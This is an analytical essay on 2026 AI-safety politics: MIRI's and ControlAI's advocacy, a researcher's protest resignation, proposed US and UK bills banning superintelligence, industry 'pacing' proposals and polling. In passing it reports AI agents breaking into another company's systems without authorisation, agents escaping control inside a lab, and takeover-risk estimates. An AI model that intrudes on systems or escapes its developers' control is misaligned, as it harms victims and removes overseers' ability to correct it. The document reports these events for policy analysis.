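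MIRI's writers also started StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. They hoped readers who came for the familiar subjects would become more willing to consider the long-term danger. Soares had objected to advocates who talk about other subjects instead of extinction. StopWatch mostly avoids that objection because MIRI stated the service's purpose openly and kept extinction in the coverage.

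MIRI reported that in June Anthropic, a company whose work MIRI wanted to stop, came out in favour of giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI, an idea close to MIRI's off switch. MIRI urged its readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt, and advertised a protest march in San Francisco. This was a small move towards grassroots campaigning, which Duleba had left to other groups in 2024.

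### Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without authorisation. The public did not learn how serious the breach was until August. Some legislators took notice, but the larger reaction came after a resignation.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, left in protest. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Within minutes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Yudkowsky named the day "Coxon Day", and Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by the time Anita Chabria wrote about it in the Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?*

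MIRI had been making the same claim for years, but Coxon could add that people inside the companies believed it, and he had given up a job to say so. A senator might suspect MIRI of exaggerating to raise money, or an AI company of exaggerating to make its products sound powerful, but neither motive would explain an employee's resignation.

Others followed him. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he had worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Shapira lists in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they have kept private once they see others doing so. He also said that most of the employees who gave interviews about extinction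 had already left their companies, because the companies discouraged current staff from talking about it. If so, the number of signatures may understate how many employees were worried.

The reaction in Washington came from both parties. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican and a strong supporter of Trump, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. According to Miotti, Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. Soares had cited Vance in 2025 as an opponent of AI regulation.

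### The British and American bills

On the day Coxon resigned, Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill, which was ControlAI's, would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international agreement against it. Miotti reported that Sobel had cross-party support. British bills rarely become law unless the government adopts them, and three days later more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt this one. Even if all of them sat in the House of Commons, they would be only about a ninth of its members.

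In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, that day, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

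The bill's two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or if it could take control from humanity or wipe it out. The bill would also restrict AI systems that might help developers build superintelligence.

The pause would generally cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval. The department could inspect models before release and order a dangerous one taken offline or disabled, as Tom's Guide explains in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke some of the rules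 could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit the assets involved.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying of superintelligence that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

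The bill resembles MIRI's proposals, but it would allow more. Scher and colleagues set the main ceiling in their draft treaty at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's figure. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴, would exceed the treaty's ceiling but fall outside the bill's pause. Better algorithms would make the bill even more permissive unless the department kept lowering its threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer using just under 10²⁵ operations could match a system that would take nearly 9 × 10²⁵ today. The bill lets the department's secretary adjust the threshold annually, and to hold ability constant the secretary would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by then.

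The pause would also end once the department had its staff and its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. A president who disliked the law could appoint people quickly and have them write weak rules. After that, only the ban would prevent companies from building superintelligence, and officials would have to recognise a forbidden system before it was dangerous. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raised a version of this problem. Computers have surpassed people at particular tasks for decades, and regulators would have to decide when a broad enough set of improvements became unacceptable. Scher and colleagues had proposed limiting computing power instead to avoid this difficulty.

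The bill goes further than MIRI by making the ban permanent, since MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually. But a later Congress could repeal the law, so the difference may matter less than it seems.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the alarm with his own proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. On the day Sanders unveiled the ban, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

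Pacing means companies keep building stronger AI but leave more time for safety work. OpenAI has described a limit on intelligence that would rise as safety techniques improved. Under a halt, the limit would stay where it was until people knew how to go beyond it safely.

Competitors can keep to a pace only if they can measure it. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and proposed using them to measure the pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of eight is equivalent, on average, to choosing between eight equally likely words. Companies could agree on how fast the figure may fall, but it would miss the many abilities that developers add after pretraining.

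The proposals differ in what they would restrict and for how long:

| Proposal | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing by AI companies | The speed of progress at the frontier | Limits rise as safety improves |
| ControlAI's draft American bill | Superintelligence only | No end planned |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new department is ready |
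| MIRI's draft treaty | Nearly all training of stronger AI, in every member country | When people can develop it safely |

Miotti wrote that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Sanders made the same point by saying that the driver of a car racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than merely ease off the accelerator.

Whether they are right depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose companies are two years from a dangerous AI. If alignment takes three more years, halving the speed of development gives researchers four years, and pacing works. If it takes thirty, which was roughly the least that Yudkowsky thought reasonable in 2023, companies would have to slow to a fifteenth of their present speed. That would be nearly a halt, and shareholders would probably object to it as strongly as to a full one. Miotti's "nothing"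 is too strong in either case, because two extra years would give governments time to negotiate.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, argued in lectures and a podcast in November that pacing may also fail when companies need it most. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano gave even odds of a disastrous outcome if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could, and saw a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. He worried that if a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed its release, the AI would be stolen because the companies' security was too weak. He wanted them to pause progress on frontier algorithms before that point and work on security and alignment.

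Christiano argues for a pause without relying on MIRI's near-certainty of extinction or its belief that the danger will arrive in one sudden step. He also asked for less than MIRI, since better algorithms are only one of the things that make AI more capable. But his position suggests that by late 2026 a researcher could start from considerably more moderate premises and still call for something close to what MIRI wanted.

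Trump refused to slow the industry. His Executive Order 14409 rejected what it called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out compulsory licences for new models, though it included some national security measures. On 29 September six technology executives signed an accord with him at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #188* that the accord gave rival companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and asked them to admit outside evaluators. On the day of the signing, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* that he had no intention of restraining AI.

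The accord is roughly pacing without a law to enforce it. Evaluators inside a company might give useful early warning of a dangerous system. But the company could keep training after the warning, and a voluntary accord would not stop a company that had not signed from going faster.

The United States and China also took a small step towards an agreement. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scher and colleagues had suggested hotlines between the two countries as a measure governments could take immediately. MIRI published a memo by Joe Rogero collecting Chinese officials' statements since 2017 in favour of international AI governance. Such statements commit China to very little,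 but they are some evidence against the assumption that it would never negotiate.

### What voters wanted and what they cared about

Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that most Americans wanted slower AI development. Polymarket, a betting site, said in a widely shared post that nearly eight in ten favoured "slowing or stopping" it, but did not name the pollster or give the question's wording. The figure also combines people who would be content with Amodei's proposal and people who wanted MIRI's, so it cannot show how many supported a halt.

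David Shor, a Democratic pollster, published more detailed results, which Mowshowitz reproduced. In Shor's polling, 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses in the next five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollster reminded them of the risk from China.

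A large share of the 64% may still think extinction very improbable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably agree that AI is likely to be something that *could* threaten humanity, and the most common estimate in the earlier survey of Americans about the 2023 statement was about 1%.

Shor also measured salience, or how much voters care about an issue compared with others. The salience of AI rose as much in a single week as in the whole previous year. Even after that rise, Shor said, AI ranked 22nd among the 39 issues he tracked, about level with crime.

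Both results matter to a legislator. If 78% of voters in a district want to slow AI down but most of them will vote based on prices and health care, their representative can vote against a pause and lose very few of them. A small number of voters or donors on the other side who care about little besides AI may have more influence. MIRI expected public concern to move politicians, and that depends at least as much on how high AI ranks among voters' concerns as on how many people agree. Mowshowitz thought AI's rank would keep rising, but doubted that all of the apparent shift in opinion would survive once AI mattered more to voters.

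### After the midterm elections

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House supporter of the bill, wrote that the party's first priorities should include a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Landes pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are separate requests. The pause would end by itself, the regulation would need a new federal department, and only another act of Congress could lift the ban. A Democratic majority might well pass some version of the regulation and drop the rest.

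About 45 local ballot measures across the country concerned data centres, and voters passed some 33 that restricted them. Landes attributed the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters who reject a data centre because of noise will not mind if the company builds it elsewhere, so the elections were not a vote for a ban. The measures do give local officials a way to obstruct AI companies, however, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had told the Los Angeles Times that governments could get leverage over the industry by controlling its water, power and data centres.

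In a speech in December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would revive his bill in January. He will have to reintroduce it because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so even a united Democratic Party would need many Republican votes. Luna's call for a special session suggests that some Republicans are alarmed, but she asked for a debate on AI, not a ban.

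### MIRI's share in the change

Casar is the clearest sign of MIRI's influence. Mowshowitz wrote that the book had directly convinced Casar of the danger, and that this had prepared him and others to act after the events of the summer. If that is right, Duleba's chain worked at least once, because a legislator read the full argument, believed it, and proposed a law far outside the Overton window of 2024. But Mowshowitz shares many of MIRI's views and did not quote Casar. Sanders, who introduced the Senate version, had relied on warnings from a wide range of experts at his forum in April.

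Soares gave the magazine Intelligencer another example, which Mowshowitz quotes. He said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but then a meeting in Washington with one representative grew until about six members of Congress had come through the room, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". They asked how much time was left and what they should do, for what Soares thought was the first time.

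The members came to Soares when they were frightened, perhaps because he had spent years warning of what they now feared, and he could offer them a draft treaty. MIRI had hoped for this in January 2024, when it argued that early work would prove useful once people became more alarmed. But a year after the bestseller and more than two years after the communications strategy, these members still had the most basic questions, and MIRI's efforts were not what had led them to come.

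Chabria made a similar judgement in the Los Angeles Times, writing that Yudkowsky had tried for years "with little luck" to make people see the urgency, and that Coxon broke through with a single post. "Little luck" is harsh, given that Yudkowsky's book reached the bestseller lists. But Chabria relied on MIRI for much of her explanation, quoting Bensinger at length on why AI companies cannot control their systems' goals.

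Although MIRI had an interest in claiming credit for starting a "global conversation", it mostly credited outside events, dating the start to Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown from executives and employees, and the rogue AI incidents. In a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, Scher wrote that MIRI had been warning of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had learned of the danger "only recently".

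A Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that autumn supports this explanation. The five witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems, but nobody from MIRI. An observer posting as Tenobrus reported that most of the senators asked good questions and already knew the details of the summer's intrusions. They reasoned that if companies do not fully understand today's models, and those models build the next ones, people will understand each generation less. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself this way.

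According to Tenobrus, the senators took this danger seriously, though they did not necessarily talk about extinction. All of them wanted new laws and stricter liability for AI companies soon. A real failure had led them to at least consider drastic laws, without the full understanding of the danger that Duleba had thought necessary. Nobody knows yet whether they will pass any, or whether a law passed for that reason would be strict enough for MIRI.

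ControlAI wrote the British bill, so it has a stronger claim to credit for it than MIRI does. It had also taken a draft to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti heads ControlAI, so his reports of its success warrant some caution. The group speaks openly about extinction but also brings legislators a text they can introduce. If that combination is what worked, the British bill is evidence for both plain speaking and the patient lobbying that MIRI mostly left to others.

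Sanders held his forum before the intrusions, and Sobel introduced his bill on the day Coxon resigned, so neither was a response to Coxon. The 70 signatures in Britain and Luna's request for a special session came afterwards. Campaigners had already persuaded a few legislators, and Coxon's post gave many more a reason to listen.

A more sceptical view is that none of the campaigners mattered much. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the ai people have been right a lot* asked whether the book contained many ideas not already in *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Dune*. The commenter thought the pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI anyway, because chatbots had become so capable. Chabria's column gives this view some support, since she introduced the danger by naming three films.

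Films cannot fully explain this, though. Reporters at the White House had presumably seen *Terminator* by March 2023, and they still laughed. Between then and 2026, the changes were mainly in the AI systems and in what insiders were willing to say about them. The idea of a treaty didn't come from the films either. MIRI and ControlAI already had a proposal, and people who are suddenly frightened tend to adopt a solution that already exists.

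Even the proposals for a ban had several sources. The October 2025 statement had made a prohibition respectable to people who had never read MIRI's work. The 10²⁵ threshold in the American bill is the one the European Union already uses to identify the most powerful models, and the new cabinet department does not come from MIRI's treaty. Ezra Klein, whose podcast had given MIRI a large audience in 2025, called in September 2026 for a ban on AI that improves itself. The podcast conversation or the summer's news may have influenced him.

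Some of MIRI's influence may also predate its public campaign. Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker form of his view, which puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more if companies rush to build superintelligence, had "gone mainstream among AI researchers". Some of those researchers probably first met the argument in essays that Yudkowsky wrote for technical readers long before 2024. If so, part of MIRI's effect on Congress came through company employees who had absorbed that earlier work. Duleba had designed the strategy to succeed without most of the recognised experts, but in September 2026 legislators listened largely because of those experts.

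### One year after the book

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year, on 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned and a week before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

The review opens with the book's public success and then describes what AI systems had done since. Coding agents could now automate tasks that take a programmer hours. By March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a national government. According to the review, agents began to get loose inside OpenAI in May, and the company did not begin to admit it until the end of July.

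Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien assessed how well the book had aged, and the events they list bear on Kraus's complaint that everyone in the story of Sable was implausibly careless. The two months between the first escapes and a public admission make that carelessness easier to believe. But Kraus had also predicted that visible harm would alarm people well before a catastrophe and that governments would respond. The alarm came much as he expected, and by December the response consisted of bills in committee, a hearing, a dialogue with China and an accord that no court could enforce.
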